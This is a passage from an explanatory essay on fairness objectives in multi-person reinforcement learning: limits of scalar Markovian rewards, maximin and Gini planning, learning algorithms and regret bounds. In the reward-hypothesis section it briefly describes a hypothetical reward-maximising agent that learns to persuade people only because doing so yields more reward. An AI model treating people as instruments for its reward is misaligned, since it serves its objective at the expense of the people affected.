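The assistant needs a reward that depends on what has already happened. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a general method, which is to assign a value to every possible history and make the reward for each step the change in that value. For maximin, the value is the lower of the two totals so far. Buying Ana's favourite first earns 0, since Ben still has nothing. Buying Ben's favourite next earns 3, because the lower total rises from 0 to 3, while buying Ana's again instead earns 0. The rewards add up to the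 final lower total, which is what the designer wants to maximise, but the same purchase can earn different amounts at different times, so the reward is no longer Markovian. Bowling and colleagues warn that in general such a reward requires complete memory of the history, which a real agent may not have. In the dessert example, the two running totals are enough, and adding them to the state makes the reward Markovian again in a larger model.

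### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result about what a single reward can express. They consider a model with k separate rewards, which here belong to k people, and an objective that ranks all policies by the people's expected returns. They then ask whether one scalar Markovian reward could produce the same ranking in the same model, with the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. Their theorem is that if any reward does so, a weighted sum does:

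R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The proof uses the policy's visit counts. The visit count of a state-action pair is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at each step, multiplied by γ for each step of delay and added over all steps. The policy's expected return is the reward for each pair times its visit count, added over all pairs. Expected return is therefore linear in the visit counts for any reward function, including each person's.

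Suppose that some scalar reward reproduces the objective's ranking. If two policies give every person the same expected return, the objective ranks them equally, so their scalar returns must also be equal. From a point inside the region of achievable visit counts, we can move slightly in any direction the model permits. If the move changes nobody's expected return, it must leave the scalar return unchanged too. Because all these returns are linear in the visit counts, it follows by linear algebra that the scalar return is a weighted sum of the individual expected returns, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

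The dessert example shows how this rules out maximin. If the assistant shops every week forever and γ is 0.9, the visit counts add up to 10. Always buying Ana's favourite gives the two people expected returns of (30, 0), and always buying Ben's gives (0, 30). Tossing a coin every week gives each purchase a visit count of 5 and the two people expected returns of (15, 15). The coin-tossing policy's visit counts are exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so under any scalar reward its value is also halfway between theirs and can't be higher than both. But its maximin score is 15, while the other two policies score 0.

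### Which objectives fail

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several objectives, including maximin. Maximin cannot be written as a single reward unless the same person is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every policy. In that case the minimum is that person's return, so the designer can use that person's reward and drop the rest. In Harsanyi's antibiotic example, patient B is worse off whichever patient the doctor treats, so a maximin doctor maximises B's utility.

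The corollary omits another exception. Suppose one action gives two people rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 4. The worse-off person is different in each case, but both people prefer a higher chance of the second action. Maximin also ranks policies by that chance, so either person's reward yields the maximin ranking. A single reward therefore fails for maximin when the people who are worst off under different policies want different things, which is also when a designer is most likely to need a rule for weighing their interests.

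Lexicographic objectives put rewards in a fixed order of priority, such as passengers' safety first and their comfort second, with comfort used only to break ties. No finite weight on safety is large enough to reproduce this order. With a weight of 1,000, for example, the agent will still give up 0.0005 units of safety for one unit of comfort. Raising the weight doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can make the loss of safety arbitrarily small by taking the less safe action rarely enough. Skalse and Abate show that a lexicographic objective can't be written as a single reward whenever at least two of its rewards each rank some policies above others and their rankings are neither the same nor exactly opposite.

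A single reward also can't express the goal of bringing as many people as possible up to a minimum standard, though for a different reason. The number who reach the standard jumps when someone crosses the threshold and is otherwise constant, while a scalar return changes gradually as the agent shifts from one policy to another. This rules out a single reward in any model where policies differ in how many people reach the standard. The more common engineering objective of maximising one return while keeping another above a floor can't be written as a single reward either, unless the floor makes no difference or the two returns rank policies identically.

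The theorem also covers rules that Skalse and Abate don't discuss. Nash welfare and the p-means below 1 are nonlinear, unlike a weighted sum, so a single reward can express them only in degenerate cases. Generalised Gini welfare uses fixed weights as long as the order of people from worst to best off stays the same. A single reward can therefore express it in a model where Ana is better off than Ben under every policy, but usually not in one where the agent can reverse their positions.

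Even the utilitarian sum sometimes cannot be written as a single reward if people's rewards have different discount factors, a point that Skalse and Abate credit to a 2022 paper by Pitis and colleagues. Suppose that at each step an agent can give Ana 1 or Ben 1.5, and that the discount factor is 0.9 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Ben's reward is worth more at the first step, but at the second it is worth 0.75 and Ana's is worth 0.9, and Ana's remains larger at every later step. The best plan therefore serves Ben once and then always serves Ana. If there is only one state, no scalar Markovian reward can rank that plan above all others, because it would have to favour Ben at the first step and Ana at the next.

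Prioritarians face a further difficulty even with a single person. A designer who wants to maximise the square root of Ana's total might put the square root into the reward for each step. A plan that gives Ana 9 on one day and nothing on the next then earns 3, and a plan that gives her 4 on both days earns 4, so the agent prefers the second plan. But the square root of her total is 3 under the first plan and about 2.83 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that no other reward would do what the designer wants. When γ is at least 0.5, any two rewards that rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions alike have returns that differ only by a change of scale and of zero point, and taking a square root is not such a change. Skalse and Abate also note that if the agent can never revisit a state, the designer can sometimes build the square root into the rewards, but this takes detailed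 knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in another one.

### Harsanyi again

Skalse and Abate point out that their theorem closely resembles Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. If we treat each possible run as an outcome and each person's return as their utility, both theorems imply that the group's objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The new theorem isn't just a special case of Harsanyi's, because Harsanyi's, as they state it, assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. A Markov decision process can have infinitely many possible runs, and a policy can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

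The two theorems also have different moral significance. Harsanyi argued that a moral observer ought to rank lotteries by expected utility, and anyone who accepts his premises has a reason to add up utilities. In reinforcement learning, an engineer adopts the corresponding premise by deciding to use a single reward, perhaps because the software requires one. That decision isn't a reason to think the sum is the right objective. In the delivery firm imagined by Fan and colleagues, the engineers raised the reward for neglected places. This only changed the weights in a sum, but the complaints were about unequal service, which a sum can't measure.

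### One good policy or a full ranking

The theorem is about ranking every policy, but a designer may only need to make one chosen policy optimal. If that policy is stationary and deterministic, a simple reward will do this by giving 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other. A designer could use such a reward to make the assistant buy cake every week. But to write it, the designer must already know which policy is best, which is what the agent was supposed to find out.

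The trick doesn't work for policies that choose at random. Under a scalar Markovian reward, each state has a set of optimal actions, and any way of choosing among them is optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no such reward can make the only optimal policy. The shopper's coin-tossing policy, the best stationary policy under maximin, has the same problem. A reward of 3 for each favourite and 2 for the cake makes coin-tossing optimal, but buying Ana's favourite forever, which leaves Ben with nothing, is then optimal too.

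Skalse and Abate focus on the full ranking because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy. A robot's training normally stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. This is a sound reason to want more than a correct optimum, but it doesn't show that every comparison must be right. A reward that misranked only policies that training never produces would do no harm. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent loses by using the closest available scalar reward. An agent can also still pursue maximin despite the theorem, because an algorithm can keep people's returns separate and apply the welfare function to them directly.

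### Is one reward enough?

These results bear on a broader dispute over the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Because so many rewards would demand the same abilities, they think the designer's choice of reward may not matter much for reaching general intelligence.

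Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and treat multi-objective learning as a specialised variation on the general problem. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports the claim about weighted combinations. Their result on square roots and similar curves contradicts the claim about risk, at least where the reward is Markovian and the designer can't tailor it to one environment. Neither result refutes the main hypothesis, because an agent could become very capable by collecting pebbles even if nobody could write maximin as a reward. But the hypothesis also guarantees nothing about how a capable agent will treat people. The pebble collector, for example, learns to persuade them because that brings in more pebbles.

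In the best-known reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. In the one-off dessert purchase, for example, with weight w on Ana and 1 − w on Ben, the favourites score 3w and 3(1 − w). The larger of these is at least 1.5 whatever the weights, while the cake scores 1, so an assistant that must choose one dessert outright will never buy the cake. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a list of rewards is the more general form, because a single reward is a list with one entry. An agent that can handle lists can therefore handle a single reward, but not the reverse.

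Much of Vamplew and colleagues' paper concerns animals, which respond to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact through separate systems that work on different timescales. This evidence helps their case less than it seems to, because by their own account evolution selected only for reproductive fitness, and the separate drives emerged from that. They accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal goals while maximising one reward, but reply that building the separate goals in is more practical than hoping they will appear.

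Their argument about oversight is stronger. If an agent records only a total, nobody can tell whether one district or one person is losing out. With separate rewards, people can see what the agent traded for what, and they can change the priorities later without starting again. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent works out policies for many possible priorities, an overseer reviews the results, and the system then switches policy or learns more. A utilitarian could welcome this too, because separate entries can still be added up. But a list of rewards doesn't settle how to combine them, and it doesn't protect people whose interests aren't on it. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach might not keep a superhuman system under control.

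### Which assumption to give up

Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the reward hypothesis by finding the exact conditions under which it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. A scalar Markovian reward can represent the goal, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for maximising expected utility:

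- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

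Maximin over total rewards breaks the fifth axiom. If the assistant shops once, the cake is better than Ben's favourite by 1, because the lower total is 1 instead of 0. If it has already bought Ana's favourite, the totals are (4, 1) with the cake and (3, 3) with Ben's favourite, so Ben's favourite is better by 2 and the factor would have to be −2. This hardly seems a flaw in maximin, since anyone who believes in taking turns thinks that what Ben should get today depends on what he got last time. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can repair such failures by adding the relevant history to the state.

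Independence is more contentious. Maximin over expected returns violates it by ranking a coin toss between two unequal plans above both of them, and giving the agent a record of the past doesn't fix this. A floor on one person's utility also violates independence. Suppose the agent must maximise the total while keeping Ben's expected utility at 2 or more. It prefers (4, 2) to (9, 1) because the second option gives Ben only 1. Now mix each option half and half with (3, 3). The mixtures are (3.5, 2.5) and (6, 2). Both meet the floor, so the agent prefers the second, which has the higher total, and its preference has reversed. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example for constrained problems in general. Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about whether such reversals are irrational, and the mathematics of rewards can't settle that question.

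Later work mostly differs in which axiom it drops. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness already excludes goals with incomparable values, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity, which someone might reject if they think no gain in convenience could justify any added chance of a death. This replaces the single reward with a list of rewards in strict order of priority. They show that optimal policies for such lists keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case, while problems with floors lose them. This helps a designer who wants safety to come before comfort, but not one who wants leximin, because leximin's first priority is whoever happens to be worst off.

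*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that an animal can have several drives without contradicting the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can merge them, but drives that set minimum requirements do contradict it. The same distinction applies when an agent serves several people. A single reward can express the goal of maximizing the sum of their returns, however many people there are, but it can't express the goal of keeping the worse-off person as well off as possible, even for just two people, if they want different things.

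Other authors want separate rewards for ethical reasons. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one reward for each virtue or moral value, so that designers can inspect the trade-offs and set minimum levels. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises the usual training of language models on human feedback for reducing complex moral judgements to one score, and recommends searching for a range of trade-offs instead of a single fixed solution. Under both proposals, someone still has to choose between several candidate policies.

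*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that the history of rewards has been shaped more by what they make easy to compute than by what they can express. That explains why engineers keep using a format that excludes maximin. With one additive reward, the Bellman equation holds, and an agent can choose its next action without tracking who has already received what.

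## How does an agent find a maximin or other fair policy?

An agent that keeps a separate return for each person can search directly for the policy whose lowest return is highest. If it has a complete model of the world, it can find that policy by linear programming, a method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. Without a model, it has to learn by trial and error, which is slower and only approximate. In the methods below, the agent tries to maximise the welfare of expected returns, so it averages each person's return over chance before comparing people. Everyone has the same discount factor unless stated otherwise.

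### Planning with visit counts

Person i's expected return, Jᵢ, is linear in the policy's visit counts, so a planner can choose the counts first and work out the policy afterwards. (Engineers call the whole list of counts an occupancy measure.)

The counts have to be consistent with the way the world works, because an agent can't act in a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s′, they must satisfy

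sum over a of d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ × sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) × d(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the count for action a in state s, μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side is the number of visits to s′, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. Any non-negative counts that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. To recover it, the planner divides each action's count by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking that action there.

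The minimum of several returns isn't linear, but adding a variable c keeps the problem linear. The planner maximizes c, requiring that Jᵢ ≥ c for every person i and that the counts satisfy the equations above. For any policy, c can be at most the lowest return, so the largest possible c is the maximin value.

In the weekly dessert example with γ = 0.9, there is one state and the counts add up to 10. Let x be the count for Ana's favourite, y for Ben's and z for the cake. The planner maximises c subject to

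3x + z ≥ c, 3y + z ≥ c, and x + y + z = 10

Adding the first two constraints gives 2c ≤ 3(x + y) + 2z = 30 − z. So c can't exceed 15, and it reaches 15 only if the assistant never buys the cake and x and y are both 5, which is the policy of tossing a coin every week.

The same approach works for other rules. Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum of returns among all the ways to assign the Gini weights to people (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020). A planner can therefore replace each person's constraint with one constraint for each assignment, which gives 2 constraints for two people but 3,628,800 for ten. A less direct version, which uses the total of the k lowest returns for each k, needs only about n² constraints for n people. Nash welfare requires the planner to maximise a sum of logarithms. That problem isn't linear, but it is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

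### The least favourable weights

Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. For maximin, the dual problem is to choose weights on people that make a utilitarian agent's best weighted sum as low as possible, so the maximin value equals that lowest sum.

To derive this, take any weights w₁, …, wₙ that are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of people's returns is never below the lowest return, and it equals the lowest return if all the weight is on the worst-off person. Maximin is therefore the problem of choosing a policy to maximise

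the minimum, over all weights, of w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

Now let V(w) be the highest weighted sum that any policy can reach when the weights are fixed at w. The maximin policy gives everyone at least c, so V(w) is at least c whatever the weights are. The minimax theorem from game theory supplies the other half. Because the weighted sum is linear in the weights and also linear in the visit counts, some choice of weights brings V(w) down to exactly c. It follows that

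maximin value = the minimum of V(w) over all weights w

At these least favourable weights, only people tied for worst off under the maximin policy can have any weight. If someone with a return above c had any weight, the weighted sum would be above c. In Harsanyi's antibiotic example, all the weight goes to patient B.

This result is useful because finding V(w) for given weights is an ordinary single-reward problem, to which the Bellman equation applies. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves that V is convex in the weights, so an algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights to lower V will approach the minimum.

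In the three-action example, minimising V(w) gives the correct maximin value but doesn't rule out an unfair policy. If the weight on Ana is w, her favourite is worth 3w a week, Ben's is worth 3(1 − w), and the cake is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, V(w) is ten times the largest of these, and its minimum is 15, at w = 1/2. Buying Ana's favourite forever also scores 15 at these weights, although it leaves Ben with nothing. So a maximin agent has to break ties between policies in the right way, as well as maximise a weighted utilitarian sum.

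### Does a fair agent need a memory?

Published results seem to disagree about whether the agent must remember what people have already received. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that there is always a stationary policy, possibly a randomized one, that is optimal for Gini welfare, and add that the same holds for any welfare function that increases with people's returns. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that a policy that uses the past achieves higher Gini welfare than any stationary policy. But in their formula the welfare is only "at least as high", which is compatible with the earlier result.

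The earlier result follows from visit counts. Any policy, however elaborate its memory, has visit counts that can be divided as described above to produce a stationary policy with the same counts. Each person then has the same expected return under both policies. Any welfare function of expected returns gives the two policies the same value, so memory has no value if the agent can choose actions at random.

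Siddique, Li and Cao support their claim with an example in which an agent has already collected rewards of (10, 0) and must choose between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5), with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If it considers only future rewards, the options score 2 and 5, so it chooses the second and finishes with (15, 5), which scores 7. It goes wrong because it plans again halfway through as if nobody had received anything yet. If it counts past rewards as well, it chooses the first option and finishes with (10, 10), which scores 10. But if every run reaches this choice with (10, 0), a planner can choose the first option before the run starts, and the agent can carry out the plan without remembering anything.

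Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had already noted that a Gini policy that is optimal from one state may not be optimal from a later one, which is why the Bellman equation can't be applied directly. They also prove that this problem disappears if the agent maximises the welfare of people's long-run average rewards and can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Early rewards then make no difference to the average.

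Memory does matter for an agent that can't choose at random. These are the expected returns in the weekly dessert example, again with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Lower return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite every week | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The cake every week | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate, starting with Ana's favourite | 15.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Buy for whoever is behind | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Toss a coin every week | 15 | 15 | 15 |

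A deterministic assistant without memory has to buy the same dessert forever, so its best choice is the cake. Strict alternation is much better but favours whoever goes first, because discounting makes the first week worth the most. The fourth policy compares the discounted totals so far and buys the favourite of whoever has the lower total. If it starts with Ana, it buys for her, then for Ben twice, then for Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana and Ben, and the gap between their totals shrinks to zero.

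Even this policy fails if the discount factor is below one half. With γ = 0.4, whoever goes first gets 3 in the first week, and the other person can get at most 2 from all the later weeks combined. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected return of 2.5. The extreme case is a single purchase, where a deterministic assistant has no later week in which to make up for the first.

The result on stationary policies has two qualifications. First, the agent needs to keep track of time if a run has a fixed length, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain. It also needs to do so if people have different discount factors, as in the earlier example where the best plan served Ben once and Ana from then on. Second, the coin-tossing policy makes Ana and Ben equal only on average. One of them may get far more in a single run, while the policy that buys for whoever is behind gives them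 both 15 every time. Wanting each run to be fair is a good reason to give the agent memory, but the objective is then no longer the welfare of expected returns.

### Learning the weights by trial and error

Linear programming needs every reward and transition probability. Park and colleagues' algorithm needs neither, because it learns from experience. A neural network estimates the value of each action under the current weights on people, which start out equal. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

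1. The agent acts and stores what happened.
2. It makes 20 copies of the network, changes the weights slightly at random for each copy, and trains each copy for one step on the stored experience.
3. It fits a linear formula to the values that the copies predict, to estimate how V changes with each person's weight.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower V, discards the copies, and trains the main network with the new weights.

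When the agent follows the best policy for the current weights, the slope of V with respect to a person's weight is that person's expected return. Lowering V therefore moves weight from people who are doing well to people who are doing badly. This also means an agent could estimate the slope by tracking each person's return directly, without making copies.

This leaves the problem of ties, which Park and colleagues solve by adding α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest if every action is equally likely. With this bonus, there is a single best policy for any given weights, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value.

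In the dessert example with α = 1, the assistant buys each favourite 38 per cent of the time and the cake 23 per cent of the time, which gives each person an expected return of 13.8. With α = 0.1, it buys the cake only 0.3 per cent of the time, and each person's expected return is 14.98. The policy gets closer to the maximin policy as α approaches zero, but the ties reappear when α is exactly zero.

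This bonus need not push the agent towards equal odds when fairness requires unequal ones, because the algorithm can adjust the weights to offset it. Suppose the shop sells only the two favourites, and Ben's is worth 1 to him instead of 3. To give them equal returns, the assistant should buy Ana's favourite a quarter of the time. The least favourable weights, 1/4 on Ana and 3/4 on Ben, make the two desserts equally valuable, so the bonus would lead the agent to buy each half the time, which favours Ana. With α = 0.1, however, the algorithm's best weight on Ana falls to about 0.22. This lowers the value of her favourite just enough for the agent to buy it a quarter of the time.

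### How well the max-min algorithm did

Park and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard utilitarian learner, which maximises the average of the rewards, and with MDQN, which adapts Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's method to the minimum. MDQN is designed to maximise the average of each run's lowest return rather than the lowest average return. The tests measured the lowest average return, so they favoured the new algorithm over MDQN.

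| Test | Max-min algorithm | Utilitarian learner | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items collected in a maze, by type | 0.96 and 2.88 | 0.76 and 2.56 | 0.64 and 0.60 |
| Returns for two species | 27 and 38 | 4 and 87 | 22 and 29 |
| Lowest return among four roads | −1455 | −2397 | −1837 |

The maze contains one item of the first type and three of the second. The max-min algorithm collected more of both, but this is weak evidence of fairness, because an agent can collect all four items without giving anything up. Maximin and the utilitarian sum therefore have the same best policy in this maze, and the utilitarian learner failed to find it. The new algorithm learned better in this test, perhaps partly because the entropy bonus makes it explore more.

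The second test involves a real conflict, because the agent manages both sea otters and their prey, and each species' return depends on its population size. The utilitarian learner, which is designed to maximize the total return, reached 91, compared with 65 for the max-min algorithm, which is designed to maximize the lowest return. But the utilitarian learner left one species with a return of only 4.

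In the third test, the agent controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction, and each road's reward falls as the total waiting time of its cars increases. Four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. The standard deviation of the four returns was 175, compared with 937 for the utilitarian learner. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal and changed nothing else, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, which is good evidence that the learned weights had narrowed it.

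But the algorithm was fair to roads, and that can be unfair to drivers. If two roads have the same total waiting time but one has a quarter as many cars as the other, each driver on the quieter road waits about four times as long on average. Maximin can only protect the people or groups that the designer has listed, so a designer who wanted to protect the worst-off driver would have to give each driver a separate return.

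The extra computation increased running time by about 8 per cent in the traffic test and fivefold in the simpler species test, compared with the same learner using fixed weights.

### Learning Gini policies

In 2020, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to Gini welfare. The first is based on DQN, which estimates the value of every action. Their version predicts a separate return for each person, and the agent takes the action whose predicted returns have the highest Gini welfare. As they acknowledge, this applies the welfare function before averaging over random outcomes, so it maximises only a lower bound on the intended objective.

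The other two algorithms, based on A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly. For each person, they compute a change to the policy that would raise that person's return. They then combine these changes using the Gini weights, with the largest weight for whoever is currently worst off. Both algorithms optimize the intended objective and can produce stochastic policies.

Each Gini weight was half the one before it, which is a strong preference for equality when there are many people. In one test, an agent divided bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre, so a gain to the worst-off computer counted 32,768 times as much as the same gain to the best-off. The other two tests were a version of the species problem and a junction with four roads. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer trained each algorithm 50 times on those two and 20 times on the data centre.

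In all three tests, the adapted algorithms achieved higher Gini welfare and less inequality than the originals. As expected, they did worse on the average. At the junction this loss was small, and cars still waited less on average under the Gini agents than under lights on a fixed cycle. The DQN version did well on the species problem but did worse than the other two at the junction. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer suggest that the agent's incomplete view of the traffic made random policies more useful there.

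These algorithms learn one policy for one set of Gini weights. Siddique, Li and Cao instead train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can choose among many policies after training. Gini weights apply to positions in the ranking from worst off to best off, not to particular people, so the user can change how much the policy favours equality but can't use the weights to favour a particular person.

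They argue on theoretical grounds that the best Gini policy always lies in the "convex coverage set", the set of policies that are each optimal for some weighted sum. This is true only if the set includes random mixtures. In the dessert example, only two deterministic policies without memory qualify, and each buys one person's favourite forever. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each scores 6, while buying the cake scores 10 and tossing a coin scores 15.

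They tested three versions of their method. The first has no memory and chooses actions deterministically, the second adds a record of the rewards so far, and the third also randomizes its choices. The tests covered the species problem, a grid where the agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and an online shop that advertises seven products. All three versions achieved higher Gini welfare than three existing methods that learn many policies, and the third version did best on the species problem.

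Siddique, Li and Cao also measured hypervolume, which is the size of the region of possible returns that the learned policies match or beat. The third version had the highest hypervolume in each test, but its lead was clear only on the grid, where it scored 24.4 against 17.5 for the best existing method. In the shop the scores were 10.62 and 10.55, a difference much smaller than the reported variation of about 2 on each.

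Siddique, Li and Cao conclude that memory significantly improves fairness. Their experiments support this for deterministic agents, because the second version did better than the first on the species problem. But they didn't test a version that randomises without memory, so their results don't show whether memory still helps once an agent can randomise. In theory it shouldn't, if the aim is to maximise the welfare of expected returns.

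### How much welfare is lost while learning?

Mandal and Gan, whose axioms favour Nash welfare, also study how quickly an agent can learn each objective. Their agent knows everyone's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step, but not the transition probabilities. It acts for T runs of H steps each. Its regret is the total welfare it loses by not following the best policy in every run.

Their algorithm is deliberately optimistic. Before each run, it considers every model of the world that is still plausible given what it has observed, and follows the policy that would achieve the highest welfare in the most favourable of these models. Either the policy does as well as hoped, or the agent learns that the model was wrong. With S states, A actions and n people, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the results are:

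| Rule | Regret is at most | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash welfare | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

In every row, regret grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per run shrinks as the agent learns. Cutting that average to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many runs. The bounds for Nash welfare grow exponentially with the number of people, but those for the minimum and Gini welfare don't depend on it.

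Nash welfare looks so much harder to learn mostly because of the units. Mandal and Gan measure it as a product of n returns, each of which can be as large as H. With five people and ten steps, the product can reach 100,000, while the minimum can't exceed 10. If we divide each upper bound by the highest possible score, the bound for the minimum becomes HS√(AT), and the bound for Nash welfare is only n times larger, at nHS√(AT).

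The two still aren't equally easy in practice, because a small error in the product can correspond to a large one in the geometric mean. With five people, a drop in the product of one thousandth of its maximum could reduce the geometric mean from a quarter of its maximum to zero.

Mandal and Gan can carry out the optimistic planning step efficiently for the minimum and for Nash welfare, but their method for Gini welfare considers every possible ordering of the people, so it takes too much computing time for large groups.

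They also improve the bound for the minimum to HS√(AT) by using a weaker definition of regret, as long as there aren't too many people relative to the numbers of states and actions. This definition adds up each person's returns over all runs before taking the minimum, so a person's good runs can make up for their bad ones. The algorithm for this case treats the dual as a game between one learner that chooses policies and another that chooses weights on people. The definition suits an agent that serves the same people every time, but it makes little sense if each run affects different people, because someone who did badly in one run gains nothing from a stranger's good result in another.

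### Smooth substitutes for the minimum

A designer can also replace the minimum with a smooth function that gives extra weight to low values without ignoring the others. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, transform each objective's value with a curve and then add up the results. Three of their curves, with the scale set to 1, are:

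- Exponential loss aversion: f(x) = 1 − exp(−x).
- Linear-exponential loss aversion: f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) + x.
- Split-function loss aversion: f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

All three are prioritarian sums if the objectives are people's utilities, because each curve climbs more slowly as x increases. They can still rank options differently. In the one-off dessert purchase, the cake scores higher than either favourite under the exponential curve (1.26 to 0.95) but lower under the linear-exponential curve (3.26 to 3.95). The split function scores them equally, because for positive values it ranks options by the Nash welfare of utilities with 1 added to each. As the scale factor c in 1 − exp(−cx) increases, the exponential sum eventually ranks options as leximin does. With a small c, its ranking is close to that of the plain sum.

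Smith and colleagues' main objection to strict maximin is that an agent with dozens of objectives would usually do nothing. Almost any action makes at least one objective slightly worse, while doing nothing scores zero on all of them. A smooth function lets the agent accept a small loss on one objective for a large enough gain on others.

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four small grid worlds, where an agent has to finish a task without causing damage. In one, it can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by going round. The agent loses 10 points for leaving a door open, so the intended solution is to take 8 moves. They repeated each test after multiplying one of the two rewards, for performance or for avoiding damage, by factors from 0.01 to 100, because how a smooth function ranks outcomes depends on the scale of the rewards.

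They report that agents learned faster with the split function than with the best earlier method, which puts a safety objective first until it reaches a fixed threshold. A smooth function also doesn't require the designer to choose that threshold. The result suggests that smooth functions are practical to train with, but it isn't evidence that they treat people more fairly than maximin or Gini welfare, because both objectives in these tests belonged to one designer and faster learning doesn't necessarily do more for the worst-off.

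## Does it matter whether people, chances or times are combined first?

Most of the learning methods described so far average each person's return over chance before comparing people. Reversing that order can change the decision, even in a single round of the dessert example. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose between Ana's favourite and Ben's. Each person's expected return is 1.5, which is more than the 1 each would get from the plain cake, but one of them always ends up with 0. An assistant that maximises the lowest expected return tosses the coin, while one that maximises the expected value of the lowest return buys the cake.

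### One toss or many

The table scores the coin toss in both orders. The cake is certain, so it gets the same score either way.

| Rule | Toss, welfare of expected returns | Toss, expected welfare | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Maximin | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

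The order makes no difference to a utilitarian. The other rules are concave, which means that a blend of two lists of utilities scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare under these rules can be lower than the welfare of expected returns but never higher.

Repetition makes the gap smaller relative to the totals. If the assistant tosses a coin for each of two desserts and doesn't discount, the lower of the two people's totals averages 1.5, half of each person's expected total of 3. Over 100 desserts the lower total averages about 138 out of an expected 150, and over 10,000 it averages about 14,880 out of 15,000. The order therefore matters most for decisions that people face only once or a few times.

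### Diamond's objection

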